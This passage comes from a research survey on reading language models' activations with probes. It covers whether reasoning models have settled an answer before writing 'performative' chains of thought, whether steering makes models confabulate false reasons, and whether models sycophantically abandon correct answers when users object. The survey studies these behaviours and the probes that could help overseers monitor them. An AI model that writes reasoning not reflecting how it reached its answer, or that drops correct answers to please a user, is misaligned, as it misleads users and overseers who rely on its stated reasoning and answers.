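| Qwen3-14B, other datasets | 78–98% | 0–21% | 0–2% | 5–47% |

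The paper defines a detection as the probe firing at the boundary or within two sentences after it. But it seems to count later firings as detections too, because the delays are long and the detections, early firings and misses add up to roughly 100%. On MATH-500, the probe for Qwen3-14B fired exactly at the boundary in only 4% of responses, and the probe for gpt-oss-20b in 27%. The results for Gemma are also inconsistent. An appendix reports that the best Gemma probe detected 95% of the boundaries on MATH-500 and missed none.

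Requiring more consecutive "final answer" readings from a probe before stopping a model's reasoning preserves more accuracy but saves fewer tokens. On MATH-500, stopping gpt-oss-20b after one such reading preserved 89% of its usual accuracy and saved 39% of the tokens. Waiting for five in a row preserved 98% and saved 26%. A warning system would face the same trade-off between false alarms and delay.

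Liu and Wang also trained a small network to decide from activations when to stop. On MATH-500, the 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 91% to 90% with this network and to 55% with their agreement rule. But the network saved 17% of the tokens, compared with 75% for the agreement rule, so much of its accuracy advantage may come from stopping later.

Both groups took their training labels from forced answers. When interrupting a model makes it give an answer it wouldn't otherwise have favoured, the probe learns from a misleading label.

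## Reading an answer before it is written

Forcing an answer interrupts the model. A probe can instead predict the final answer from activations while the model reasons undisturbed. If such a probe is right early on, it is tempting to conclude that the model has already decided and that the rest of its reasoning is for show. That conclusion depends on a chain of claims:

1. A probe can predict the final answer early in the reasoning.
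2. The text so far does not give the answer away.
3. The probe detects the final answer and not just a word the model is about to write.
4. The model uses the information that the probe reads.
5. The model has therefore decided.

Any of these claims can be false even if the earlier ones are true. For example, a model about to write "It could be Sydney" must represent "Sydney" in some form just before writing it, even if it ends up answering "Canberra".

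### Attention probes

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied two large open reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The models answered questions with four options, A to D. The questions came from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of a broad exam-style test that mostly requires recall, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions.

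The researchers used attention probes, which pool the activations of all the tokens in the response so far. For each token *t* with activation hₜ, the probe computes a weight aₜ. It then adds up weighted scores for the four options:

aₜ = exp(q·hₜ) / Σₛ exp(q·hₛ)

z = Σₜ aₜ (V hₜ)

The learned list of numbers *q* determines each token's weight aₜ, and the weights add up to 1. The learned matrix *V* turns an activation into four scores, one per option. The probe converts the four totals in *z* into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing it by the sum of the four exponentials.

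Suppose a response has three tokens, for which q·h is 0, 2 and 0. The middle token then gets a weight of 0.79. If its activation gives option B a score of 3 and all other scores are zero, the total for B is 2.36 and its probability is 78%. With equal weights, B would get only 48%. A probe that read only the last token would give every option 25%, because all the scores at that token are zero.

Boppana and colleagues trained the probes on MMLU-Redux responses cut off at random points, so that the probes would work on responses of any length. The label was the option the model eventually chose, whether or not it was correct. Averaged over all positions in new responses, the best probe for R1 predicted the model's choice 88% of the time. A linear probe on a single token reached 32%. An attention probe trained on random labels reached 28%, so the best probe was not simply solving the questions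 itself. On GPQA-Diamond, the probes trained on MMLU-Redux predicted the model's choice 68% of the time for R1 and 51% for gpt-oss-120b.

These averages include the end of each response, where the text often reveals the answer, so they don't show how early the probes succeed. On MMLU-Redux, however, the probes were already well above chance when the reasoning began. On GPQA-Diamond, they started near chance and improved gradually.

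### Comparing the probe with a reader of the text

To find out what the text reveals, Boppana and colleagues gave the question and the reasoning so far to another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. This monitor had to predict which option the first model would choose, or reply "N/A" if the text gave no clear sign. The researchers also cut off the reasoning at the same points and made the first model answer.

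*Reasoning Theater* calls reasoning performative when the model is internally confident of its answer but continues to write as if it were still working it out. In one example, R1 was asked what "New World Order" meant. The probe gave option B over 90% from the start, but the model wrote that it needed to "recall the term" and went through all four options three times. Goodfire, the company where most of the researchers work, explains in a summary with the same title that "performative" is not meant to imply deception.

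The researchers measured performativity by comparing how fast the accuracy of each method rises over a response:

performativity rate = |slope of probe accuracy − slope of monitor accuracy|

They fitted smooth curves to the accuracies, computed the slopes for every 5% of the response and averaged the differences. If the probe's accuracy rises steadily from 0.80 to 0.90 while the monitor's rises from 0.40 to 0.90, the slopes are 0.10 and 0.50 per response, and the rate is 0.40. They calculated a second rate using forced answers instead of the probe. The table also shows what happened when they stopped the reasoning as soon as the probe was confident and used the probe's prediction as the answer.

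| Model and questions | Rate, probe | Rate, forced answers | Tokens saved by stopping early | Accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 | 67.7% | 96.7% |
| R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 | 33.4% | 100.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 | 61.3% | 94.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 | 26.1% | 98.2% |

Boppana and colleagues conclude that reasoning is often performative on easy questions and mostly genuine on hard ones. This fits R1 well, but gpt-oss-120b's rate of performative reasoning on GPQA-Diamond is still about half its rate on MMLU-Redux. The weaker probe can't fully explain this, because forced answers give a similar figure without a probe.

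Even when the rate is near zero, the probe may also be reading something that the text doesn't reveal. If the probe's accuracy rose from 0.50 to 0.80 and the monitor's from 0.30 to 0.60, the rate would be zero even though the probe was 20 points ahead throughout. The savings from stopping early also support this. For R1 on GPQA-Diamond, stopping at 95% confidence saved a third of the tokens without losing accuracy, so even on hard questions the probe became confident before the model had finished writing its reasoning.

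The monitor was instructed not to solve the question itself and to prefer "N/A" to an early guess. On an easy recall question, a capable model could often predict R1's choice by answering the question. The comparison therefore shows that R1 had not yet stated an answer in its text, which is what matters to someone who reads the reasoning for signs of commitment. It doesn't show that the probe detected anything that couldn't be predicted from the question.

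Smaller versions of R1, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, had a smaller gap between probe and monitor on MMLU-Redux. Boppana and colleagues suggest this is because the questions are harder for these models, which have to reason more to answer them. But the probes were also less accurate, averaging 55% for the smallest model, and this narrows the gap regardless of how the model reasons.

Some of the reasoning was genuine. On a question about Python, R1 at first favored an answer that would be right in Python 2. At the 38th step it wrote that the question was about Python 3, and both the text and the probe's prediction changed to another option. R1 also wrote fewer reconsiderations, realizations and corrections when the probe was at least 90% confident from start to finish (0.020 per step, against 0.045 in other responses). However, changes in the text did not reliably coincide with changes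 in the probe's reading. Reconsiderations tended to follow shifts in the probe for R1 on MMLU-Redux and to precede them for gpt-oss-120b, but both patterns depended on how the researchers set the time window.

### How often internal and visible answers line up

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, compared internal and visible answers after every reasoning step in nine models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on seven sets of questions. They read the internal answers with the logit lens, which needs no training. It uses the model's own last operation to turn activations from earlier layers into probabilities for the next token. They counted the model as internally committed if the correct answer's token got a probability above 0.3, and the answer as visible once it had appeared anywhere in the text.

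On average, the two measures agreed on 61.9% of steps. Agreement ranged from 92% for the 7-billion-parameter version of R1 on MMLU-Pro to 4% for Qwen2.5-32B on ProsQA, a planning task.

This percentage is hard to interpret as a measure of early commitment. If the lens never passes 0.3 in a ten-step response and the answer appears only in the last step, the two measures agree on nine of the ten steps, even though the lens never detected a commitment. The two measures can also disagree because the text named the answer first, for instance while listing the options. On MMLU-Pro, agreement was about 90% for the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 but 19% for the 14-billion version. Such a large gap within one model family looks more like sensitivity to answer format than a difference in how the models reason.

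Li and colleagues also sorted the disagreements into types. The largest type (58.0%) consists of steps where the lens reading barely changed. They interpret these steps as text the model writes after it has committed, but this type would also include steps where the reading stays low. Better evidence is that accuracy barely changed (by −0.002) when they replaced the text of steps that belonged only to this type, while replacing neighbouring or random steps lowered it more. This supports the earlier finding, from cutting and altering reasoning, that models write many steps their answers don't depend on.

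Across 35 combinations of model and question set, Li and colleagues found that agreement tended to be lower where reasoning improved accuracy more (a correlation of −0.42). This seems to contradict Boppana and colleagues, who found the largest mismatch on easy questions. But the correlation depends heavily on ProsQA, and the rank correlation was not significant. On GPQA-Diamond, the only question set both studies used, Li and colleagues found fairly high agreement for all nine models (70 to 81%), which fits the idea that text and internal state move together on hard science questions.

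The logit lens is also especially open to the objection that it reads the next word, because it uses the model's last operation, which predicts the next word.

### The next name or the final answer?

A model that weighs several options writes their names as it goes, so a probe trained to predict its final answer may only be detecting the name it is about to write. To control for this, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, train two separate probes on the activation at the token just before a candidate's name. One predicts the name the model is about to write, and the other predicts the final answer. When these are different candidates, the two probes can't both do well by detecting the same thing.

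The researchers used invented puzzles in which the model has to work out which of several named candidates satisfies a set of rules. Qwen3.5-4B wrote out its reasoning and solved 98.7% of them. From its correct responses, they selected 353 in which it named a wrong candidate before the right one, and took the activation just before the first wrong name.

The two probes face different odds. With *K* candidates, guessing the final answer succeeds 1/K of the time. The next name is always a wrong candidate here, so a probe that has learned only to avoid the right one would succeed 1/(K − 1) of the time. The researchers therefore subtract a separate baseline from each accuracy:

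emission gap = (accuracy for next name − its baseline) − (accuracy for final answer − its baseline)

For Qwen3.5-4B, the probe for the next name was right 96.6% of the time, against a baseline of 23.4%. The probe for the final answer was right 22.1% of the time, against a baseline of 18.6%. The first probe's gain over its baseline was about 70 percentage points larger than the second's. For Llama-3.1-8B, this difference was 57.5 points.

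The probe could read the final answer only when the model was about to write it. Sixteen tokens before the answer's first mention in the conclusion, the probe was right 18% of the time, which is chance. Its accuracy was 39% four tokens before the mention and 86% one token before, then fell back to 39% two tokens after. Testing the probe only at one token before the mention would have made it look like an excellent detector of the model's decision.

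A probe could also miss an answer that is there. To check this, Han and colleagues added the right candidate's activation to the states the probe reads, at different strengths, and retrained the probe. Accuracy was 31.7% at one tenth of full strength and 24.9% at one thirtieth, compared with 22.1% without the addition. So if the final answer was present in this form, it was very faint. The model could still hold it in a form that this small probe can't read.

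The researchers then replaced the activation just before one candidate's name with the activation from just before another's in the same response. The next name changed to match in 70% of cases, compared with 9% when the replacement came from a random position. The final answer changed in 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without a swap. The test was exploratory, and some of its success is unsurprising because the activation before a name must contain what the model needs to write that name. The swaps show that this activation strongly affects the next name, but they don't rule out an effect on the final answer, because the researchers had not decided in advance how small a change would count as no effect.

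These puzzles are an extreme case, because the models probably hadn't worked out the answer at the positions tested. Llama-3.1-8B answered them at chance level without written reasoning. One would expect to find no readable answer in a model that is really working through a problem.

### A case where the final answer dominates

Han and colleagues also report a counterexample. They gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions from MMLU, with its reasoning mode on, and used the same kind of attention probe as Boppana and colleagues. The next-mention target here was the first option letter to appear in the next 64 tokens. The test covered every position in the reasoning where this letter differed from the model's final choice.

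Here the final answer was much easier to read. At layer 22, the probe for the final choice beat its baseline by 63 percentage points, and the probe for the next letter beat its own by 23, across 467 questions. Several checks suggest that the probe for the final choice was not just picking up letters in the text:

- Before the model had referred to any option by letter, the probe already beat the baseline by 40 points.
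- Copying the most recently mentioned letter would have beaten it by only 17.5 points.
- On the 102 questions that the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's wrong choice 80% of the time and the correct option 12% of the time.

The last result also bears on the comparison with the text monitor. A probe that only recognized the correct option from the question would have produced the opposite result, so the probe was tracking what the model would choose, at least in this model.

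The final choice stays the same throughout a response, so a probe can pool evidence for it from every token, while the next letter keeps changing. The difference between 63 and 23 points therefore doesn't measure how much information the model holds about each target.

It is still unclear why the order reverses. Between the puzzles and the MMLU questions, the researchers changed the task, the model, the reasoning mode, the positions and the probe. To separate some of these factors, they tested two models on both tasks with the same kind of probe, but the probe for the next mention failed to train reliably on the puzzles, so they couldn't make the comparison. In an exploratory result for Qwen3.5-4B on MMLU, the final answer was again easier to read at layer 19. On the puzzles, the next name was easier to read in this same model, so a difference between models can't be the whole explanation.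 A natural guess is that models can recall many MMLU answers immediately but have to work out the puzzles, though no experiment here isolates that factor.

### Probes before any reasoning

The surest way to rule out hints from the written reasoning is to read the activations before the model writes any. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) did this in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* with five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. These models follow instructions and can reason step by step when told to, but were not specially trained to reason.

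The models answered yes-or-no questions of four kinds, such as whether the sentence "Kylian Mbappe went in studs up" is plausible. Each prompt ended in "Let's think step by step:", and the researchers saved the activation at the colon. Their probe is the difference between two averages:

w = average activation before "yes" answers − average activation before "no" answers

Each new question's score was the cosine similarity between the activation and *w*. "Yes" and "no" were randomly assigned to the options A and B, so the probe could not succeed by detecting a preference for one letter.

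The AUROC was above 0.9 in 14 of the 20 combinations of model and task. For each combination, the researchers also took 50 questions that the model had answered correctly and replaced its reasoning, once with three dots and once with a slightly altered version that implied the opposite answer. The table gives the range across the five models.

| Task | AUROC before reasoning | Answers changed when dots replaced the reasoning | Answers changed by misleading reasoning |
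|---|---|---|---|
| Does the sentence contain an anachronism? | 0.99–1.00 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Is the action socially acceptable? | 0.99–1.00 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Is the sports sentence plausible? | 0.81–0.96 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Does the conclusion follow logically? | 0.69–0.88 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

The probes did worst on logical deduction, where written reasoning helped most. Gemma 2 9B, for example, answered 65% of those questions correctly without reasoning and 90% with it. Cox and colleagues infer that the models work out the answer to these questions while they write. But replacing the reasoning with dots changed at most 20% of the correct answers on this task, so in many cases the model could reach its answer without the written steps. Either it computed the answer in the few tokens after the colon, or the information was already present in a form the probe missed.

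### What steering did to answers and reasons

Cox and colleagues then tested whether the models use this direction. They added multiples of *w* to the activations at every token after the prompt, pushing towards the wrong answer on questions the model had answered correctly. As a control, they used random vectors of the same length at right angles to *w*.

Steering along the probe's direction changed more answers than the control did for every model and task. *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, a conference abstract of the same work, puts the rate at over 50%. That figure means little without the control comparison, because a model so disrupted that it guesses between two options would also change about half its answers, and strong steering in random directions approached that rate. The difference from the control was clearest in the two largest models, where random steering had less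 effect.

A second language model then judged the written reasons behind the changed answers. In some responses, the model had invented facts to fit the new answer, which Cox and colleagues call confabulation. For example, one steered model wrote that the footballer Lionel Messi is a basketball player, which made a sentence about him sound plausible. Other responses showed what Cox and colleagues call non-entailment, where the reasons were true but the answer didn't follow from them. In one case, a model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit and then rejected the statement that limes were the cheapest.

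Cox and colleagues argue that confabulation shows steering did not just destroy the model's ability to reason, since finding a false premise that supports a given conclusion takes some skill. But many responses were less coherent. In a random sample of 200, the judge found confabulation in 47, non-entailment in 40, and both false premises and a conclusion that didn't follow from them in 108.

The non-entailment cases may not show that the answer bypasses the written reasoning, because the researchers were still steering when the model wrote its answer and may simply have made the word "yes" or "no" more likely at that moment. Stopping the steering before the final sentence would show whether a changed starting point carries through the reasoning by itself, but they leave that test to future work. Li and colleagues' evidence that models use the direction they read has a similar weakness. Removing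 the direction that corresponds to the answer's own token changed whether one model was right in up to 55% of 20 cases, but it also makes that token harder to write.

Cox and colleagues also tested one reasoning model, gpt-oss-20b. The AUROC before reasoning exceeded 0.9 only on the anachronism task, and even there, steering changed barely more answers than steering in random directions did. They suggest that a model trained to reason relies more on what it writes.

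### Why one token is enough before reasoning

Three differences can explain why Cox and colleagues' single-token probes succeeded while Boppana and colleagues' were barely better than guessing.

One is position. Before the reasoning, the probe always reads the same colon at the end of the same kind of prompt. At that point, the model can attend to the whole question and is about to start its response. Within the reasoning, a single set of probe weights has to work at thousands of different tokens, including commas and tokens in the middle of a calculation. The model can store its favoured answer at a few tokens and retrieve it later through attention, so it doesn't need to copy the answer to every token. Gemma stores its confidence in its answer at a line break in this way. An attention probe imitates this retrieval by learning which tokens to read.

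Results for one of the smaller R1 models, with 7 billion parameters, support this explanation. Han and colleagues gave their probe only the last 64 tokens. A quarter of the way through the reasoning, it predicted the final choice 29% of the time, compared with 27% for always guessing the most common letter. Boppana and colleagues' probe for the same model could use the whole response and was right 64% of the time, averaged over all positions. That average includes the end of the response, where the choice is easier to predict, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but a short window clearly leaves out useful tokens.

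The labels also differ, because "yes" and "no" keep the same meaning throughout each of Cox and colleagues' tasks. When Cox and colleagues translated their probe directions into vocabulary, they found words such as "impossible" for the anachronism task. A letter from A to D, however, means something different in every question, so no single concept marks all the questions whose answer is B. This may be why Han and colleagues could not read the answer from the last prompt token on MMLU. Their probe for the option's position was right 26.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

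Finally, Boppana and colleagues' models wrote long, free-form responses. Single-token probes can work during reasoning if the text is regular enough, as they did with Zhang and colleagues' five-line template.

### From decoding to a decision

How much of the argument holds depends on the task:

| Models and task | Can a probe read the answer early? | Is the probe ahead of the text? | Does it read more than the next word? | Does the model use what it reads? |
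|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 and gpt-oss-120b, MMLU-Redux | Yes | Yes | Yes in Qwen3-8B on similar questions | Not tested |
| R1 and gpt-oss-120b, GPQA-Diamond | Weakly at first | Somewhat, more so for gpt-oss-120b | Not tested | Not tested |
| Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, name puzzles | No | No | No | Swaps often changed the next name in Qwen3.5-4B but rarely its answer |
| Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5, anachronisms, social and sports questions | Yes | Yes, nothing is written yet | Probably, since the answer comes much later | Probably, but steering may act on the answer word |
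| Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5, logical deduction | Partly | Yes, where it can read the answer | Probably | Same doubt about steering |

No row supports every claim with evidence from the same models. The case is strongest for questions a model can answer by recall or quick judgement, and weakest for problems it has to work through.

Even a complete row would not settle what "decided" means. A probe can predict an answer because the question makes that answer very likely, just as one can predict that a good student will get an easy question right before the student has read it. The readings taken before reasoning could be predictions of this kind. For example, the concept "impossible" is active while the model processes a sentence about a soldier with an iPhone. This predicts the answer well, but the concept is a judgement about the sentence and not necessarily a commitment to a reply.

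"Decided" could mean that the model would give this answer if it had to reply now. Replacing the reasoning with dots tests this directly, and most answers in Cox and colleagues' experiments passed. The word could also mean that nothing in the remaining reasoning could change the answer. Many answers on the anachronism task were not decided in this sense. Although the probes predicted them almost perfectly (AUROC of at least 0.988), altering a few words in the reasoning reversed between 52 and 78% of them. The probes were just as accurate on social questions, but the same kind of alteration reversed 10 to 38% of those answers, so probe accuracy did not indicate how easily an answer could be reversed.

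## Resistance to being talked out of an answer

A user can also get a model to reverse its answer, often just by objecting. An answer's strength is the probability the model currently assigns it, and its stability is whether it remains probable when the model takes something new into account.

### When is a probable claim also a stable one?

Philosophers encountered this difference when they asked how probable a claim must be before someone counts as believing it. According to the Lockean thesis, a person believes any claim to which they give a high enough probability, such as 0.95 or more. In a lottery with 100 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 0.99 probability of losing, so the thesis has the odd consequence that a person would believe each ticket will lose while knowing that one will win.

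In *The Humean Thesis on Belief*, Leitgeb holds that belief corresponds to a degree of belief that is stable as well as high. Under the strict definition in *A Joint Theory of Belief and Probability*, a claim is stable if its probability stays above the threshold given any other claim that could be true alongside it. "Ticket 1 will lose" is not stable, because its probability drops from 0.99 to 0.5 given that the winner is either ticket 1 or ticket 2. One such case is enough to disqualify a belief, and *Stability and Scepticism in the Modelling of Doxastic States* argues that Leitgeb's theory may be too sceptical for real life.

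Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, replace this all-or-nothing test with a score. Suppose a model gives similar support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway", but also finds "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible. The two beliefs are equally strong, yet the one about Oslo is more fragile, because the model hasn't ruled out a rival. The stability of a belief P is

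stability = claims x for which P stays above the threshold given x ÷ all claims x

where x runs over every other claim that the model does not reject. If there are 20 such claims and "Oslo is in Norway" stays above the threshold given 17 of them, its stability is 17/20 = 0.85.

### Reading stability from activations

Dies and colleagues compute this score with two probes. The first reads single statements and divides its probability among "true", "false" and "neither". The "neither" examples in its training data are about invented things, such as a city called Norminsk. The model counts as believing a statement if the most probable label is "true", and as not rejecting it if that label is "true" or "neither". The threshold is the lowest probability of "true" among the statements the model believes.

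The second probe reads the activations for sentences of the form "Given x, P", such as "Given Surat is in India, Oslo is in Norway". The researchers use its probability for "true" as the probability of P given x. They trained it on 6,750 such sentences, labelled by a fixed rule. If x is labelled "true" or "neither", the sentence gets the label of P. If x is labelled "false", the sentence gets "neither".

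This rule ignores whether x is related to P. Because "Oslo is in Sweden" is false, putting it before either "Oslo is in Norway" or "Paris is in France" gives the label "neither". A low score therefore shows that support for a claim weakens easily when other statements precede it, but not that the model has detected a conflict between those statements and the claim.

The researchers tested 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. For a typical model, the strength of a belief explained 46% of the variation in stability for cities, 39% for medicines and 47% for words. Noise probably accounts for some of the rest, but not all of it. After the researchers removed what strength could explain, the same claims still tended to be unusually stable or fragile across models, with median rank correlations of 0.23 to 0.31. But all the models were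 given the same sentences, so this agreement could come from the wording as well as from how the models' beliefs fit together.

A more practical test is whether fragile beliefs change when someone objects. Dies and colleagues paired beliefs of almost equal strength but different stability. They asked the model whether each statement was true, then challenged it three times with messages such as "I'm not convinced." Movement is the average size of the change in the probability of the model's first answer after each challenge. If that probability goes from 0.95 to 0.80, 0.85 and 0.60, the changes are 0.15, 0.05 and 0.25, so the movement is 0.15.

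The less stable beliefs moved more in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject. The median differences for the three subjects were small, from 0.011 to 0.026. The 95% confidence interval was entirely above zero in only 11 combinations and entirely below it in one. Movement includes increases in support, so the result doesn't show that models abandon less stable beliefs more often.

The scores depend on the type of probe. A support vector machine, another linear classifier, gave broadly similar results. A mass-mean probe, built from the average activation in each class, gave weaker and less consistent results, perhaps because it suits a two-way choice better than a three-way one. The researchers also tried a second way of estimating the probability of P given x, based on sentences of the form "x and P". This pushed most scores close to 1 and lowered the 83.3% figure to 72.2%. But both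 methods ranked beliefs similarly, so an overseer could trust the order of two scores more than a value such as 0.85.

### Firm answers that still give way

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, separated strength from susceptibility without a probe. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. On multiple-choice questions, they measured how firmly a model holds its answer against a rival, and how far a user's suggestion moves it:

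gap = log P(own answer) − log P(suggested answer)

push = gap before the suggestion − gap after it

Suppose a model gives its own answer a probability of 0.80 and a rival answer 0.10, so the gap in log probability is log 8 ≈ 2.08. After the user suggests the rival, the probabilities are 0.50 and 0.40, and the gap is 0.22. The suggestion reduced the gap by 1.86. The model keeps its answer, but the same reduction would have changed it if the gap had started at 1.5.

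A model that rarely changes its answers may be hard to influence, or it may just start with large gaps. The researchers compared 13 versions of open models from five families, before and after post-training, which turns a model that only continues text into an assistant. Post-training made the gaps about two to twenty times larger. When a suggestion came in the prompt, before the model had answered, firm answers mostly stayed the same.

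Firmness protected answers much less in conversation. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", models without post-training mostly kept their right answers. The post-trained assistants gave up more than half of their least firm right answers and between 6 and 52% of their firmest. Naming an alternative, as in "I think the answer is B", changed even more answers. OLMo-2 then switched on all of its firmest answers, and the Mistral and Llama assistants on nearly all of theirs, but Qwen2.5 switched on only about a quarter.

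Yao and colleagues call this compliance, because a response to evidence should depend on how firm the answer was. Their models replied with a single letter, and it matters that they had no room to reason.

### Predicting a change of answer

An overseer trying to predict which answers a model will abandon can read its activations without changing the conversation, whereas asking the model how sure it is may alter the result. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs* (2026) reports persuasion experiments on six models in which asking for confidence scores made the models easier to persuade.

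*Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (He, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2025) studies Gemma 3 4B on multiple-choice mathematics questions. It uses a ridge regression at each layer to predict, from the last token's activation, whether the model will change its answer on the next turn. When the follow-up was "Think again", the predicted probability of a change rose from 0.50 at the first layer to 0.89 at layer 3 and stayed near that level. When the follow-up was "You are wrong", it never exceeded 0.58.

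These numbers are hard to interpret because the paper presents them as predicted probabilities but also says it scores the probes by accuracy, and it gives no error bars. A signal that is complete by layer 3 might also reflect something simple, such as whether the model changed its answer earlier in the conversation. The experiment also doesn't compare the probes with the model's confidence, which could have given the same prediction without a probe.

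Lee (2026) makes that comparison in *Room to Reconsider*. Lee gave Qwen3 and OLMo-2 models four-option questions and saved the activation just before the first answer. The user then wrote, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The model could reply freely up to a token limit before giving its final answer. Lee tested whether the probe could predict which initially correct answers the model would abandon.

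The confidence in this comparison is the probability of the letter the model chose, not a number it stated. A probe alone never significantly beat it. Combining the two worked better than confidence alone in three of four runs:

| Model | Reply limit (tokens) | AUROC, confidence | AUROC, confidence and probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 96 | 0.747 | 0.804 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1,024 | 0.797 | 0.841 |
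| OLMo-2 7B | 256 | 0.754 | 0.806 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 1,024 | 0.777 | no gain detected |

The last run contained only 58 abandoned answers, which may be too few to train a useful probe. In the other runs, the activations held some information about an answer's stability that its probability did not. Probability alone could not fully predict stability, because even with the longer limit, Qwen3-4B abandoned 11% of the right answers to which it had given a probability of at least 90%.

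### A direction for giving in

If a single direction made models give in to objections, an overseer could monitor or remove it. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026) searched for one in Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B. The models answered trivia questions and then faced four kinds of objection: simple doubt, a claim of expertise, an expression of upset, and an appeal to what others think. Qwen replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 41.8% of cases and Llama in 43.1%.

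The researchers took activations after the objection, just before the model's reply. For each question on which some objections succeeded and others failed, they subtracted the average activation in the failures from the average in the successes. The candidate direction is the average of these differences. It had to pass a validation protocol with four parts:

1. **Held-out questions.** They held out whole questions instead of single conversations, because conversations about the same question are nearly identical.
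2. **Shuffled labels.** As a control task, they repeated the whole procedure 20 times with the outcomes shuffled within each question.
3. **A positive control.** The same procedure had to find a direction known to exist, namely the one that separates prompts with an objection from prompts without one.
4. **A pass mark set in advance.** The direction needed an AUROC of at least 0.70, and had to beat the average for shuffled labels by more than two standard deviations.

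Both models failed. The best AUROC was 0.582 for Qwen and 0.548 for Llama. Only Qwen's was above the level set by the shuffled labels, and by less than 0.01. The positive control scored 1.000 for both models.

In a pilot with 52 conversations about 13 questions, the direction had an AUROC of 0.81 on the cases used to compute it, but 0.53 on held-out questions. Without the protocol, this result could have looked like a success. The positive control is easy because the objection is in the text, so it shows that the procedure works but doesn't show that it would detect a faint signal.

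Two months later, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, reported a search through eight models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, this time with 568 questions and five wordings of each kind of objection. No model with 3 billion parameters or fewer passed, consistent with the earlier negative result, but all three larger ones did: Qwen2.5-7B (0.778), Qwen2.5-14B (0.720) and Llama-3.1-8B (0.710).

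The researchers tested whether the models use the direction by removing it from the activations at every layer and counting how often the models still switched from right answers to wrong ones after an objection.

| Model | Passed the 0.70 mark? | Change in right answers lost (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Yes, clearly | −4.8 | −8.3 to −1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Yes, barely | +1.4 | −2.0 to +4.8 |
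| Qwen2.5-1.5B | No | −2.1 | −5.9 to +2.1 |

Qwen2.5-7B lost about a quarter fewer answers than it otherwise would have, so most of the behaviour remained. Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that a direction affects a model's behaviour only where a probe detects it well. The table supports this only weakly, because the interval for the smallest model also includes a drop of 4.8 points.

### Why the results differ

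Model size explains part of the disagreement, but the studies also measure different things. Lee's probe measures how vulnerable an answer is. It compares answers to different questions, so it can succeed by detecting which questions the model finds hard. Aamir and Bin Adil measure whether a particular objection will succeed. They compute their direction from conversations that share the same question and first answer, so anything the model computed before the objection, including its confidence, is the same in each and can't contribute to the direction.

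A weakness of their design is that, within a question, the successful and unsuccessful objections are of different kinds. If one kind generally works better on a model, a direction that only detects that kind will predict some of the outcomes. Shuffling the labels doesn't rule this out, because it also breaks the link between the kind of objection and the outcome.

The effect of each kind of objection differs between models. In the first study, simple doubt overturned 50% of Qwen's right answers and 38% of Llama's, while expressing upset overturned 38% of Qwen's and 52% of Llama's. The pattern held across several wordings of each kind for Qwen and the 8-billion-parameter Llama, but not for the small Llama, where the original effect had depended on the exact sentence. A probe trained on one kind of objection may therefore work poorly on another, as the gap between "Think again" and "You are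 wrong" in the Gemma experiment also suggests.

The choice of layer can decide a close result. Lee found that picking the best layer after seeing the test scores inflated the probe's AUROC by about 0.02, and avoided this by choosing the layer within the training data. Llama-3.1-8B passed the 0.70 threshold by only 0.01, so a bias of about 0.02 would be enough to change whether it passed.

Some outcomes are also hard to label or reproduce. A model that gives in often repeats its old answer while rejecting it ("it's not Mars, it's Venus"), so a program that looks for the right word marks the reply correct. In the two small models, such grading missed 18 to 24 percentage points of the lost answers. Aamir and Bin Adil also found that running a model with less precise arithmetic changed about one label in ten, and no probe can predict such borderline cases well.

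Finally, what the model writes in its reply can determine whether it keeps its answer. Lee trained a probe only on wrong first answers, to predict which ones the model would correct after an objection, and tested it on right first answers. If a general readiness to change led the model both to correct wrong answers and to abandon right ones, the probe should also predict which right answers it would abandon. It did when replies were short, with an AUROC of 0.57 to 0.69. When the model had room for 1,024 tokens, the AUROC ranged from 0.41 to 0.60 and the probe added no predictive value beyond confidence. The activations were recorded before the reply and were the same in both conditions, so the difference must come from what the model wrote next.

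A reading taken before a long reply can therefore miss the change. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) instead reads activations at the end of each sentence of a model's reasoning. Its probes use these activations to estimate how strongly the model leans towards a wrong answer the user has suggested, so the estimate can be tracked as the model reasons.

### When a model should change its answer

The same objection that makes a model abandon a right answer can make it correct a wrong one. Let *a* be the share of answers that are right at first, *k* the share of those that the model abandons, and *c* the share of wrong answers that it corrects. Lee writes the effect of an objection on accuracy as

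change in accuracy = (1 − a)c − ak

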